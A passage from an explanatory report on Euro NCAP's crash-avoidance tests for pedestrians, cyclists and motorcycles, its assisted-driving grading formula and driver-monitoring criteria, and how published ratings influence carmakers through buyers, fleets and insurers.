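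Under Euro NCAP's 2023 protocol, pedestrians cross at night under street lamps while the car uses its low beam. In another night test, an adult walks along an unlit road ahead of the car, which uses its high beam. This second test resembles a type of crash that made up 3 percent of all crashes in the British data but 14 percent of the fatal ones.

The night tests still take place on dry tarmac. In the British data, it was raining or snowing in more than a quarter of the crashes with pedestrians crossing in the dark, compared with 17 percent of all the crashes. The 2023 protocol includes cyclists and motorcyclists only in daytime tests.

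### Cyclists

The Dutch research institute TNO set up a consortium of around 20 companies, including carmakers and their suppliers, to prepare the cyclist tests. It began by studying severe crashes in six countries. Op den Camp, Ranjbar and colleagues (2015) found in *Overview of Main Accident Scenarios in Car-to-Cyclist Accidents* that three patterns accounted for 63 to 78 percent of the deaths and serious injuries. In two, the cyclist crosses the car's path, from one side or the other, and in the third the cyclist rides ahead of the car in the same direction.

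Even these figures required some guesswork. The Dutch records did not fit the project's categories, so the researchers divided 517 deaths from side impacts equally between the two crossing directions. They also had to decide how much each country should count. Equal weights gave the Netherlands a fifth of the total, while weights based on cyclist deaths per million inhabitants gave it 38 percent. (Both versions left out Italy.)

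The consortium then tried out its draft tests, and *CATS verification of test matrix and protocol* (Uittenbogaard, Op den Camp and van Montfort, 2016) reports these trials in detail. A 2015 Volvo XC90 avoided or softened most collisions with a cyclist dummy crossing at 10 km/h or less, but did not brake at all when the dummy crossed at 15 or 20 km/h. The radar had detected the dummy with enough confidence to brake, but the camera's detection reached that level too late, partly because its software looked for the full circular motion of pedalling and the dummy's legs did not move.

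The researchers kept the target's legs still because observation had shown that many cyclists stop pedalling as they cross a road. They changed its posture from level pedals to one foot up and one foot down. Volvo's simulations suggested that this looked more like a cyclist, and most riders in Dutch observations approached crossings that way. The change was therefore realistic, but it also shows how the design of a test target can shift towards what existing sensors recognise.

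Feasibility also affected the impact locations. The draft put the impact at the edge of the car (0 percent) for cyclists from the nearside and at its centre (50 percent) for cyclists from the farside. Trials and simulations showed that the two tests were about equally hard, so the consortium moved the nearside impact to 50 percent and the farside impact to 25 percent to make the farside test the harder one. Both new locations were within the range found in real crashes. Euro NCAP didn't adopt the harder version, and its 2019 protocol puts the impact at 50 percent from either side.

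A pedestrian can stop within a step, but a cyclist travelling at 15 km/h who brakes at 4 m/s² needs 2.2 metres, which makes the cyclist easier to predict in this respect. In the consortium's simulations, the car brakes only once the cyclist can no longer stop before reaching the car's path, which can be well before the bicycle gets there.

### Turning cars, opening doors and motorcycles

For 2020 Euro NCAP added tests in which the car turns at a junction or reverses towards a pedestrian. The 2023 protocol extended the turning tests to cyclists and added motorcycles. It also has a test for what cyclists call dooring, in which someone in a parked car opens a door in front of a passing bicycle. Apart from the crossing pedestrians, its main tests are these:

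| Conflict | Car's speed (km/h) | Other road user's speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks along the road ahead | 20–60 | 5 |
| Cyclist crosses from the nearside, in view | 10–60 | 15 |
| Cyclist crosses from the nearside, behind an obstruction | 10–60 | 10 |
| Cyclist crosses from the farside | 10–60 | 20 |
| Cyclist rides ahead in the same direction | 25–60 | 15 |
| Car turns across a pedestrian's path | 10–20 | 5 |
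| Car turns across an oncoming cyclist's path | 10–20 | 15 |
| Car reverses towards a pedestrian | 4 or 8 | 0 or 5 |
| Cyclist passes a parked car as a door opens | 0 | 15 |
| Motorcycle stands still ahead | 10–60 | 0 |
| Motorcycle brakes ahead | 50 | 50 |
| Car turns across an oncoming motorcycle's path | 10–20 | 30–60 |
| Car drifts towards an oncoming motorcycle | 72 | 72 |
| Car drifts towards an overtaking motorcycle | 50 or 72 | 60 or 80 |

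In the dooring test, a technician starts to open the driver's door when the cyclist is 8 metres away, or about 1.9 seconds from reaching it. The car must warn the person inside or hold the door shut.

The turning test is harder with a motorcycle than with a bicycle because the car has to detect the motorcycle from much farther away. Two seconds before impact, a bicycle doing 15 km/h is about 8 metres from the collision point, and a motorcycle doing 60 km/h is about 33 metres from it. The sensors must detect a narrow object at that distance while the car is turning towards the motorcycle's path. In the two tests where the car drifts out of its lane, it has to steer back because braking alone would not keep it out of the motorcycle's way.

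### When good braking earns no points

Euro NCAP began scoring the fronts of cars for pedestrian impacts long before it tested whether cars brake for pedestrians. Laboratories fire replica heads and legs at the bonnet and bumper and measure the forces. Under the 2019 protocol, a car that scores fewer than 22 of the 36 available points in these impact tests gets no points for braking for pedestrians or cyclists.

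The rule exists because braking often reduces the speed of an impact without preventing it. At test speeds above 40 km/h, a car can earn full marks and still hit the pedestrian at up to 40 km/h, so the pedestrian's injuries then depend on the design of the car's front. Systems also fail to detect some people. Without the rule, a manufacturer could make up for a dangerous front with software that works well on a dry track.

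The drawback is a sharp threshold. The car in the worked example by Schram and colleagues earns 4.3 points for braking, under 2016 rules that already had the 22-point limit. It would total 26.3 points if its front scored 22, but only 21.5 if its front scored 21.5, because it would lose the braking points. A buyer comparing the two totals could easily conclude that the lower-scoring car brakes badly for pedestrians, even though the braking is identical. By 2023 Euro NCAP had lowered the threshold to 18 points, which left fewer cars in this position but kept the principle.

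### Which crashes the scenarios represent

A scenario may be worth testing because the crash is common, because it kills many people or because a track can reproduce it well, and these criteria often favour different scenarios. In the British data, pedestrians hidden by a vehicle accounted for 14 percent of crashes but only 4 percent of fatal ones, while pedestrians crossing in the dark accounted for 21 percent of crashes and 42 percent of fatal ones. A programme designed only to save lives would have started with tests in the dark, but Euro NCAP started with a hidden child, aScenario that made up a quarter of the 2016 braking score, and had no night tests.

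The decision to concentrate on crossing pedestrians holds up better. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (2026), examined German and Swedish crashes. Cases in which a car going straight hit a crossing pedestrian made up 52 to 69 percent of the crashes and 63 to 82 percent of the deaths, depending on the database and the weighting. These crashes are thus both the most common kind and the most deadly. (The research team included staff from Toyota, Volvo, two insurers and a test track.)

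Their figures for reversing are less stable. Reversing cars caused 7 percent of the pedestrian crashes in the raw German sample, but 17 percent after the researchers weighted it to match all crashes reported to the police. In the weighted data, reversing cars caused about 3 percent of the deaths. Whether reversing deserves a test therefore depends on how one corrects the sample and how much importance one gives to minor injuries.

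A scenario can also match the main pattern of a crash and miss much of its detail. Petersson and colleagues studied 140 crossing crashes and found posts, fences, bins or similar objects near the pedestrian in 124 of them, whereas the track tests kept such clutter away. The cases were not a random sample, so the exact proportion means little, but clutter is clearly normal where these crashes happen. Real pedestrians also move differently from the dummy, which crosses at a right angle and a steady speed. At a junction in Stockholm, people sped up just before stepping into the road, and at a crossing in Norway many took a diagonal short cut.

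Crash records are also limited as a guide to automated driving because they mostly show where human drivers fail. A conflict that people handle easily will rarely appear in them, even if an automated system would handle it badly.

Adding more scenarios may not solve the problem of detail. Sander and Lubbe (2018) tried several ways of reducing crashes at junctions to a small set of tests and found none that predicted how well emergency braking would perform in the full range of crashes. Small changes in the definition of a scenario changed whether the car avoided the collision. They recommended running many more cases in simulation and using a limited number of physical tests to check the simulations. The pedestrian tests are also sensitive to how a scenario is defined. A car can wait for the pedestrian to enter its path before braking, and still avoid a collision, at up to 63 km/h when the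 impact location is 75 percent, but only up to 21 km/h when it is 25 percent.

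## Grading assisted driving by both competence and driver engagement

In an emergency braking test, a robot steers the car and nobody inside needs to pay attention, so the score reflects only the car's performance. With assisted driving, safety also depends on how well the driver supervises, which the system's design affects. Euro NCAP first tested assisted driving systems in 2018 and launched a separate grading for them in 2020.

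### How a better system can lead to more crashes

A crash in assisted driving usually happens when the system mishandles a situation and the driver doesn't correct it in time. In a hypothetical example, a basic system mishandles 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres, and its driver, who often has to step in, fails to correct 1 percent of them, which results in one crash. A better system mishandles only 20, but its driver has come to trust it and fails to correct 10 percent, which results in two crashes. Better steering and braking reduce crashes only if the share of errors the driver misses grows by a smaller factor than the number of errors shrinks.

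There is some evidence that drivers do relax. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), in *Euro NCAP launches ratings for advanced driver assistance systems* (2020), cites a Dutch Safety Board report that found drivers overestimated lane-keeping systems that require hands on the wheel, didn't know their limits and disengaged from driving. ETSC gives no rates, so this doesn't show whether the lapses outweigh the benefits. But Euro NCAP (2020) credits assisted driving with reducing fatigue, which may make people better supervisors on a long trip, although ETSC expects more fatigue if drivers are allowed to take their hands off the wheel.

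Schram's *Euro NCAP's First Step to Assess Automated Driving Systems* reports a 2018 survey in which more than 70 percent of drivers believed they could already buy a car that drives itself. The survey asked which of several brands sold such a car, and only 11 percent clearly answered that none did. That wording invites people to pick a brand, so the survey may overstate how many drivers were mistaken.

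### The trial of ten cars in 2018

The ten cars ranged from the Toyota Corolla and Nissan Leaf to the Mercedes C-Class and Tesla Model S. All combined lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Euro NCAP's working group took the car-to-car scenarios from the emergency braking tests, extended them to motorway speeds up to 130 km/h, and added cars that change lanes in front of the test car. Test drivers also let each car steer itself through an S-bend and then steered around a small obstacle themselves to see how the system reacted.

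Most systems could stop smoothly for a stationary car only from speeds up to about 60 km/h. Above that, they relied on warnings or emergency braking, which on four of the cars worked only up to 80 or 90 km/h. The Tesla braked smoothly at every speed tested. Schram treats this smooth braking as a danger, because a driver could mistake the system for full automation and the car could not directly check whether the driver was watching.

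The Tesla also differed in that its Autopilot switched off when the driver steered around the obstacle, while the other nine systems kept helping. Euro NCAP judged the BMW 5 Series and DS 7 Crossback too cautious to be of much use, the Tesla too helpful, and the other seven balanced.

That verdict rested largely on judgement. Schram concedes that the scenarios had only an "intuitive link" to accident data and that Euro NCAP still needed objective criteria for overreliance. The trial showed how cars behaved with test drivers, which is weak evidence of how owners behave after months of use.

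### The lower of two scores, plus a third

Euro NCAP turned the idea of balance into a formula in 2020. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), each car gets up to 100 points in each of three areas. Vehicle Assistance covers how well the car controls its speed and steering. Driver Engagement covers how well it informs, monitors and cooperates with the driver. Safety Backup covers what happens when something goes wrong. The total is

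total = min(Driver Engagement, Vehicle Assistance) + Safety Backup

Euro NCAP calls the lower of the first two scores Assistance Competence. A total of 160 earns "Very Good", 140 "Good", 120 "Moderate" and 100 "Entry".

The two most instructive cars of the 2020 round were the Mercedes GLE and the Tesla Model 3. The scores below come from Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz GLE Active Distance Assist DISTRONIC with Active Steering Assist* (2020) and *Tesla Model 3 Autopilot* (2020).

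| Part | Maximum | Mercedes GLE | Tesla Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer information | 25 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| System status display | 25 | 25.0 | 16.5 |
| Driver monitoring | 25 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving collaboration | 25 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| **Driver Engagement** | **100** | **85.0** | **36.5** |
| Speed assistance | 25 | 23.0 | 16.7 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 40 | 28.9 | 40.0 |
| Steering assistance | 35 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
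| **Vehicle Assistance** | **100** | **86.9** | **91.7** |
| System failure | 25 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Unresponsive driver | 25 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Collision avoidance | 50 | 44.5 | 50.0 |
| **Safety Backup** | **100** | **89.5** | **95.0** |

The Mercedes total is 85 + 89.5 = 174.5, and the Tesla total is 36.5 + 95 = 131.5. Euro NCAP drops the decimals, so InsideEVs lists them as 174 and 131 in its results for all ten cars:

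| Car | Assistance Competence | Safety Backup | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes GLE | 85 | 89 | 174 | Very Good |
| BMW 3 Series | 82 | 90 | 172 | Very Good |
| Audi Q8 | 78 | 84 | 162 | Very Good |
| Ford Kuga | 66 | 86 | 152 | Good |
| Volkswagen Passat | 76 | 61 | 137 | Moderate |
| Tesla Model 3 | 36 | 95 | 131 | Moderate |
| Nissan Juke | 52 | 72 | 124 | Moderate |
| Volvo V60 | 71 | 49 | 120 | Moderate |
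| Renault Clio | 62 | 43 | 105 | Entry |
| Peugeot 2008 | 61 | 40 | 101 | Entry |

### Names and advertising

A quarter of the Driver Engagement score depends on what the manufacturer tells people before they drive. A system name containing a form of the word "assist" earns 10 points and a neutral name earns 5. A name that suggests automation, such as one containing "auto" or "pilot", earns none. Accurate advertising, a quick-start guide and a clear handbook each earn 5 points.

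In the 2018 trial, Schram classed four names as misleading: Connected Pilot (DS), Co-Pilot360 (Ford), ProPilot (Nissan) and Autopilot (Tesla). Volvo's Pilot Assist passed because the name also included "Assist". The handbooks were extremely cautious, but videos from BMW and Tesla showed drivers taking their hands off the wheel. In its Model S sheet, *Automated Driving 2018* (2018), Euro NCAP credited one Tesla video with explaining the system clearly but said many others showed the car apparently driving itself.

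Euro NCAP repeated the criticism in 2025, when it called the name Autopilot inappropriate. Auto Express' *Tesla struggles in new driver-assistance tests with Autopilot name deemed misleading* reports that Tesla declined to comment to the magazine but pointed to a disclaimer in its online configurator, which states that the features need active supervision and don't make the car autonomous. Euro NCAP had already accepted that Tesla's handbook was accurate. The disagreement is about whether accurate small print offsets a name that people hear every day. In the 2018 survey, between 10 and 40 percent of respondents believed that a given brand sold a self-driving car, depending on the brand. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the survey did not separate the effect of names from that of advertising or news coverage.

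An assisted driving system's name alone can change its grade. In 2020, a name such as "Steering Assist" would have added 10 points to the Model 3's score, bringing it to 141.5 and raising its grade from "Moderate" to "Good". That is a lot of weight to give a name, since the assessment did not measure how names affect drivers.

Tesla has since renamed its more capable supervised system in Europe from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). ETSC expects member states to vote on EU-wide approval soon, possibly on 15 December. Auto Bild reports in *Wann entscheidet die EU über Teslas assistiertes Fahren?* that seven EU countries have already cleared the system. The new name contains a form of "assist", so it should qualify for all 10 points.

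### Checking that the driver is watching

The Mercedes GLE scored 48.5 points more than the Tesla in Driver Engagement, but none of that lead came from driver monitoring, where both cars scored 10 out of 25. Both inferred the driver's presence from steering wheel input. The GLE had no cabin camera, and the Tesla had one but didn't use it to monitor the driver.

The 10 points were for meeting UN Regulation No. 79, the international rule on steering systems, so any legally approved system should have earned them. Under that rule, the car had to show a visual warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel and sound an alarm within 30 seconds. It then had another 30 seconds to switch off. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than two kilometres in that minute. The other 15 points were for systems that monitored the driver directly, such as with a camera, but Euro NCAP was still developing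 its tests for these.

A hand on the wheel is poor evidence of attention, since a driver can rest one there while reading a phone. Euro NCAP tightened the monitoring requirements in 2024 and changed them again in Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). Detecting hands on the wheel is now worth only 5 points, and systems that sense nothing but turning force get none of them. The remaining 20 points are for recognising distraction and responding to it:

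- **Long distraction (6 points):** The driver looks away from the road once for a long time.
- **Short distraction (6 points):** The driver keeps glancing away and back.
- **Phone use (8 points):** The driver divides attention between the road and a phone.

The manufacturer submits evidence, and the laboratory spot-checks it with different movements, because a camera that detects a turned head may miss a driver who moves only their eyes. A car can also earn up to 4 bonus points, within the same cap of 20, if it disables assisted driving for the rest of the journey after three distractions within half an hour.

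The rules are looser for assisted driving than for ordinary driving in one respect, the timing of warnings. If a car normally warns after a three-second glance away, it may wait up to 4.5 seconds in assisted mode, and at 130 km/h it travels 162 metres in that time. The manufacturer must keep the stricter timing in at least some situations where attention is critical, such as complex traffic. The longer delay is a reasonable way to keep drivers from getting annoyed and switching the monitoring off, but it also gives them a little of the leeway that the balance principle is meant to discourage.

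Even good eye tracking shows only where drivers are looking, not whether they are paying attention. The 2020 protocol envisaged systems that would check for "brain-on" as well as "eyes-on", but the 2026 distraction tests cover only visual distraction. ETSC raised this problem in 2020, when manufacturers proposed hands-off assisted driving with cameras as the safeguard. It argued that monitoring would have to detect attention and work for every driver in every situation, and it preferred to allow hands-off driving only in cars that need no supervision.

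The points therefore measure features that ought to keep drivers attentive. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to observe ordinary owners of cars with high and low engagement scores over time and compare how often they look away and how quickly they react. Euro NCAP's protocols include no such study, so a score of 85 is better read as expert opinion about the design than as a measurement of attention.

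### When the driver steers too

Another quarter of the Driver Engagement score comes from what Euro NCAP calls the pothole test. At 72 km/h, with lane centring on, the driver turns the wheel five degrees one way and then the other over four seconds, as if avoiding a hole in the road. Instruments record the force needed. The laboratory repeats the manoeuvre with lane centring off and compares the forces.

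Under the 2020 rules, a car earned 5 points if the system increased the force by less than a third, and none if it more than doubled the force. The car earned another 20 points if the system kept helping throughout, 10 if it dropped out but came back by itself, and none if the driver had to switch it on again. The Mercedes earned full marks. Euro NCAP called the Tesla's system "more authoritarian than cooperative" and gave it zero because it resisted the driver and then disengaged.

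The theory is that a driver who can nudge the car within its lane keeps steering a little and so stays involved. If every correction either meets resistance or shuts the system off, the driver learns to leave the wheel alone. This is plausible, and resistance is also a hazard when the driver needs to swerve. For 2026, Euro NCAP added a second manoeuvre that takes the car half a metre over the lane marking, and it no longer gives partial credit to a system that shuts off during the pothole manoeuvre.

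### Cut-ins and cut-outs

In a **cut-in**, a slower car moves from the next lane into the test car's path. In a **cut-out**, the car ahead changes lanes to avoid a stationary vehicle that it had been blocking from view. All ten cars struggled with both in 2018. WardsAuto's *Europeans Advised ADAS Can't Do It All* reports that Euro NCAP found them "seriously lacking" and concluded that only an alert driver could have prevented the crashes.

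The 2020 tests come in an easier version for Vehicle Assistance and a harder one for Safety Backup. In the faster cut-in, the test car travels at 120 km/h and the other car at 70 km/h, so the gap closes at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. In the easier version, the other car finishes its lane change 1.5 seconds before the cars would collide, when it is 20.8 metres ahead. A test car that starts braking only then must slow at 13.9²/(2 × 20.8) = 4.6 m/s² to avoid a collision. This is just within the limit of about 5 m/s² that Euro NCAP sets for cruise control braking.

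In the harder version, only half a second remains before the collision. Avoiding it from that point would take a deceleration of 13.9 m/s², far more than tyres can deliver. The car must therefore respond during the lane change of about three seconds, while the other car is still partly in its original lane. As with the pedestrian at the kerb, the system has to act on a prediction.

In the faster cut-out, the lead car travels at 70 km/h and begins to swerve three seconds, or 58 metres, from the stationary target. The harder version reduces this to two seconds, or 39 metres. The laboratory has to use a real car as the lead car.

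By 2020 the Model 3 avoided a collision in all the cruise control scenarios and needed emergency braking only in the most critical cut-ins and cut-outs. In 2025 the Model S avoided them all without emergency braking. Euro NCAP had presented these scenarios in 2018 as proof that drivers must stay alert, but the scenarios no longer show this for the best cars. Drivers of those cars must still supervise because of situations outside the test, which they can't easily identify and seldom experience.

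Cut-ins and cut-outs made up only about 9 of the 300 points available across the three areas in 2020. That rose to about 13 in 2026, when Euro NCAP's protocol included versions with motorcycles.

### Blocked sensors and unresponsive drivers

To simulate a failure, technicians cover each sensor in turn, for example by putting radar-absorbing material over the radar. They do this before the car starts, while someone is driving it manually, and while the assistance is active. The system should remain off or switch off, and give the driver the reason.

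The Mercedes and the Tesla both earned all 25 points, but the standard was lenient. A system could keep operating for two minutes after losing a sensor, or 3.7 kilometres at 110 km/h, and still get full marks. The 2026 protocol keeps this limit but adds a harder test in which technicians cover only half of a camera's view.

To test how a car responds to an unresponsive driver, the test driver sets it to 80 km/h on an empty track, lets go of the wheel and ignores every warning. In 2018, about half the cars eventually switched off their steering and speed control and rolled on without guidance, while the others stopped in their lane. The 2020 protocol gave 20 points for a controlled stop and reserved 5 for safer responses, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, which regulations restricted at the time.

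Cars still differed widely in the 2024 results. The Mercedes C-Class moved to the hard shoulder and stopped, according to ETSC's *"Wide differences" in safety of driver assistance systems says Euro NCAP* (2024). The BYD Atto 3 stopped steering but maintained its speed, which is arguably worse than switching off completely. Since 2026, cars have also earned points for responding when the driver falls asleep, even for a microsleep of a few seconds, by warning the driver and leaving a larger gap to the car ahead.

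### Does the minimum rule work?

If Euro NCAP had averaged the Tesla's scores for driver engagement (36.5) and Vehicle Assistance (91.7), the result would have been 64.1 and the total 159.1, less than a point short of "Very Good". Tesla could then have reached the top grade by improving its speed assistance slightly, without doing anything to keep drivers engaged. Under the minimum rule, Tesla can raise the combined score for the two categories only by improving engagement, where each extra point counts in full.

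The rule is less useful for a car whose two scores are already close. If Mercedes had added a camera worth all 15 remaining monitoring points, its Driver Engagement score would have risen to 100, but its Assistance Competence score would have risen by only 1.9 points because it was capped at the Vehicle Assistance score of 86.9. The grading therefore gave Mercedes almost no incentive to add the only feature that would have checked whether drivers were looking at the road.

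The rule also doesn't match the argument for it. If strong assistance makes a poorly engaged driver more dangerous, a car with 36 for engagement and 92 for assistance should score worse than one with 36 for both. Under the formula they score the same, because the rule withholds credit for the extra assistance but doesn't penalise it.

In practice, the more capable car would probably score higher, because Safety Backup repeats many of the same tests. A car that avoids a stationary, slower or braking car using cruise control alone earns points in both areas, and so does one that stays in its lane through the S-bend. These shared tests account for about 34 of the 100 points in Safety Backup. Counting them twice is defensible, since automatic braking protects an inattentive driver whatever caused the inattention. But it also lets a car make up for weak driver engagement, which the minimum rule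 was supposed to prevent.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* explicitly includes unbalanced cars with a good safety backup in the "Moderate" grade. The Passat and the Model 3 both received that grade in 2020 for nearly opposite reasons, so a buyer needs the separate scores to see what is wrong with either car.

### The gradings of 2024 and 2025

For the 2024 round, Euro NCAP added motorcyclists, pedestrians and cyclists to Safety Backup. The BMW i5 and Mercedes C-Class earned "Very Good", while the Volkswagen ID.7 and Volvo EC40 earned "Good". The BYD Atto 3 was "Not Recommended", partly because its cruise control handled stationary vehicles poorly.

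Euro NCAP graded nine more cars in June 2025 (*Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, 2025). The Porsche Macan, Kia EV3, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X were rated "Very Good". The small Renault's result suggests a system doesn't have to be expensive to be well balanced. The table also includes scores from Sagathevan (2025) and White (*'Misleading': Tesla autopilot slammed by European safety authority*).

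| Car | Assistance Competence | Safety Backup | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | 85 | 92 | Very Good |
| XPeng G9 | 71 | 71 | Good |
| Mazda CX-80 | 62 | 79 | Good |
| Volvo EX30 | 62 | 72 | Moderate |
| MG ZS | 65 | 62 | Moderate |
| Tesla Model S | 30 | 94 | Moderate |

Euro NCAP criticised the Volvo for showing alerts only on a central touchscreen and for letting drivers keep using the system after repeated hands-off warnings. Tesla did lock such drivers out, but Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) still gave the car only 30.9 for Driver Engagement, compared with 96.1 for Vehicle Assistance. Five years earlier, the Model 3 had scored 36.5 and 91.7. The models and the rules differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but Tesla's engagement score was still far below its assistance score. The Model S's cabin camera still played no part in monitoring the driver.

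### What now counts towards the stars

Euro NCAP keeps the gradings outside the star rating because assisted driving is usually an optional extra. The 2026 protocol keeps them separate "for the time being", but parts of the assessment now count towards the stars through the new Safe Driving stage. These include driver monitoring, cruise control performance and speed assistance, the last of which already counted.

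The BMW iX3, for example, earned five stars in July 2026. Its Safe Driving result includes full marks for how its cruise control handles pedestrians and cyclists and for how it moves off again after a stop, according to BMW Group's *BMW iX3 achieves highest "five star" rating in first Euro NCAP test* (2026). Euro NCAP's *BMW iX3* (2026) also rates the car well for detecting driver distraction and impairment. InsideEVs reports that the car scored 73 percent for the whole Safe Driving stage, enough for five stars in 2026 and 2027 but below the 80 percent required from 2028.

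Euro NCAP also links the two schemes directly. If a car offers assisted driving, even as an option, the system must earn at least half the available points in both Driver Monitoring and Driving Collaboration. Otherwise the car gets no driver monitoring points in its star rating, so a poorly designed optional system can lower the score even of cars sold without it.

This threshold partly fills a gap in the minimum rule, because a car can't compensate for missing it with strong braking. The 2025 Model S would have missed it on both monitoring (5 of 20 points) and collaboration (1 of 25). The Mercedes GLE, the best car of the 2020 round, would also have missed it, with only 10 of 25 points for monitoring.

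## How published ratings put pressure on manufacturers

Euro NCAP can't order a manufacturer to change a car, so its tests influence design only if manufacturers expect a poor score to cost them money. The usual explanation for why they expect this is that buyers, company fleets and insurers take notice of the published score. Euro NCAP also announces new requirements years ahead, and manufacturers budget for the engineering and equipment they will need to keep their star ratings.

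Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars of one model a year and could add emergency braking for €150 per car. If the resulting five-star rating raised sales by 11 percent, the maker would equip 111,000 cars at a total cost of €16.65 million. That pays off if, before the cost of the braking, it earns more than about €1,500 on each of the 11,000 extra cars. A luxury brand probably does, but a budget brand may not.

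### Do buyers respond to ratings?

The 11 percent figure comes from *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025), which analysed new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, bases its Top Safety Pick award on eight tests. It changes the results it requires from year to year, so a car can gain or lose the award without any change in its test results. By holding those results constant, Duong and Scott separated the effect of the award from the effect of being a better car. For a typical model, the award raised market share from 0.6 percent to about 0.66 percent.

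Some of this increase may come from advertising, since manufacturers and dealers promote the award. Manufacturers gain the sales either way, but the possible effect of advertising makes the estimate weaker evidence of how many buyers look up ratings themselves.

Dealers have reported much larger effects. According to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, Volvo dealers sold 41 percent more S60s in the week after a good result than in the week before, and Subaru dealers sold 14 percent more Foresters. These figures are self-reported and cover only two weeks. The institute also surveyed 275 Jeep dealers, whose Patriot had received the lowest rating, for Cicchino's *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (2013). Patriot sales declined only slightly, so good publicity may help a car more than bad publicity hurts it.

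The European evidence is weaker because it consists mostly of sales totals. Only about half of the new cars sold in 2013 had five stars, according to ETSC's *Europe’s car safety framework needs ‘overhaul’* (2016). By early 2016 the share was 73 percent, according to Van Ratingen's *Euro NCAP for safer cars* (2016). It was also 73 percent in 2021. These totals don't show that buyers were looking for stars, because if most cars on sale have five stars, most buyers will end up with one whether or not they care about the rating.

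The Dacia Sandero is a prominent counterexample. It was the best-selling car in Europe in 2024, with 200,299 sales, according to Euro NCAP's *Year in Numbers 2024*. Euro NCAP had given it two stars in 2021. Many buyers evidently cared more about a low price than a high rating, or never checked the rating.

### Fleets and insurers

A fleet manager can exert more pressure than a private buyer because one purchasing rule can exclude a model from thousands of orders. In 2023, companies registered 67 percent of new cars in Germany and 79 percent in Portugal, according to Transport & Environment's *Unveiling Europes corporate car problem*. The same campaign group puts the corporate share of EU carmakers' sales at 62 percent in *How the new EC can create a made in EU EV market*.

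Some public bodies require five stars for the cars they buy. British central government departments must buy cars with a valid five-star rating, according to ETSC's *UK government will only buy five star Euro NCAP-rated cars* (2021), and the Finnish and Swedish transport agencies set the same rule for their own fleets. Sweden also made the stars part of its national road safety plan. The European Commission's *Safety Ratings 2018* (2018) reports that the country aimed to raise the share of new cars with the top rating from 57 percent in 2014 to 80 percent by 2020.

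Government departments, however, buy only a small part of the cars registered to organisations. Global NCAP's *FleetSafe* advises companies to adopt five-star purchasing too, but this isn't evidence that they do. The registration figures therefore indicate how much pressure fleets could apply, but not how much they do.

Insurers have helped to develop the tests. Thatcham, the insurers' research centre, led an international group that designed an emergency braking test intended partly for insurance ratings. If insurers charge less for cars with emergency braking, manufacturers have a reason to fit it. But insurers set premiums according to the claims they expect, so they could offer that discount even if Euro NCAP didn't exist. The spread of emergency braking may therefore be due partly to insurers rather than to Euro NCAP's ratings.

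### What manufacturers do with advance notice

In June 2012 Euro NCAP announced that emergency braking would count towards its star ratings from 2014. The technology was then unavailable on 79 percent of the cars on sale in Europe, and 66 percent of manufacturers didn't offer it on any new model, according to WardsAuto's *Euro Safety Ratings Add Autonomous Emergency Braking*. Van Ratingen told just-auto that manufacturers had "two to three years" to put it on their cars. Euro NCAP warned that after that, five stars would be "practically impossible" without it.

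About 14 months after the announcement, Euro NCAP's *2013 AEB Fitment Survey* (2013) found that most manufacturers still offered no AEB system, and that fitment had risen only modestly among those that did. This is unsurprising, because adding a radar or camera to an existing model is expensive and manufacturers prefer to wait for the next redesign. Euro NCAP therefore needs to give long notice to influence a design. According to van Ratingen's *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2025), Euro NCAP published strategic plans in 2010, 2014, 2017 and 2022, and had begun work on the 2029 revision by November 2025.

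Manufacturers rarely disclose what they spend to earn stars, so the evidence that ratings put pressure on them is indirect. Many pay to have their cars assessed, which suggests that the results have commercial value. New Chinese brands have also sought high ratings. Euro NCAP says the number of Chinese cars it assesses has risen nearly tenfold since 2021.

Occasionally a test leads directly to a change in a car. FIA Region I's *InReview 2025* (2026) reports that a seat latch on the MG 3 failed during testing in 2025, and that MG redesigned the parts and recalled cars already sold. That was a mechanical defect, whereas fitting emergency braking to every car of a model is a commercial decision, which Euro NCAP's scoring rules are meant to influence by changing which choice is profitable.

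### Why optional equipment earns little credit

A car's main rating counts only standard equipment, so a manufacturer can't improve that rating with an optional safety system that few customers buy. RoadSafe's *AEB makes an impact* reports that the Alfa Romeo Giulia, SEAT Ateca and Volkswagen Tiguan all earned five stars in 2016, the rule's first year, with emergency braking as standard.

The rule is hardest on makers of small cars, where a few hundred euros can decide a sale. They can get around it with a second rating, for cars fitted with an optional safety pack. Under the terms in Euro NCAP's 2018 rating review (Euro NCAP, 2018), the car needed a main rating of at least three stars, and the pack had to be available on every variant in every European market. The pack also had to be fitted to 25 percent of the cars sold in the first three years and 55 percent in the next three.

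The weakness of this compromise is that a manufacturer could advertise five stars while three-quarters of its early customers drove the version with the lower rating. Few manufacturers used dual ratings, however. Euro NCAP's *2017* (2018) counts six models with them, all superminis or small family cars, and there were three in 2019. One was the Citroën C5 Aircross, which reached five stars only with the pack, according to Thatcham Research (2019).

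In early 2024, Euro NCAP gave high awards to most of the smaller panel vans it tested, but most of the crash avoidance systems on those vans were optional extras. It called it troubling that so few vans on the market had them. Vans differ from cars in other ways, since their buyers may care more about running costs, but this suggests that a published score has much less effect when it doesn't depend on standard equipment.

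### Minimum scores in every area

Under the rating scheme used until 2025, each star level had a minimum score in all four areas. These were the limits for 2020–21, when car-to-car emergency braking counted under Safety Assist:

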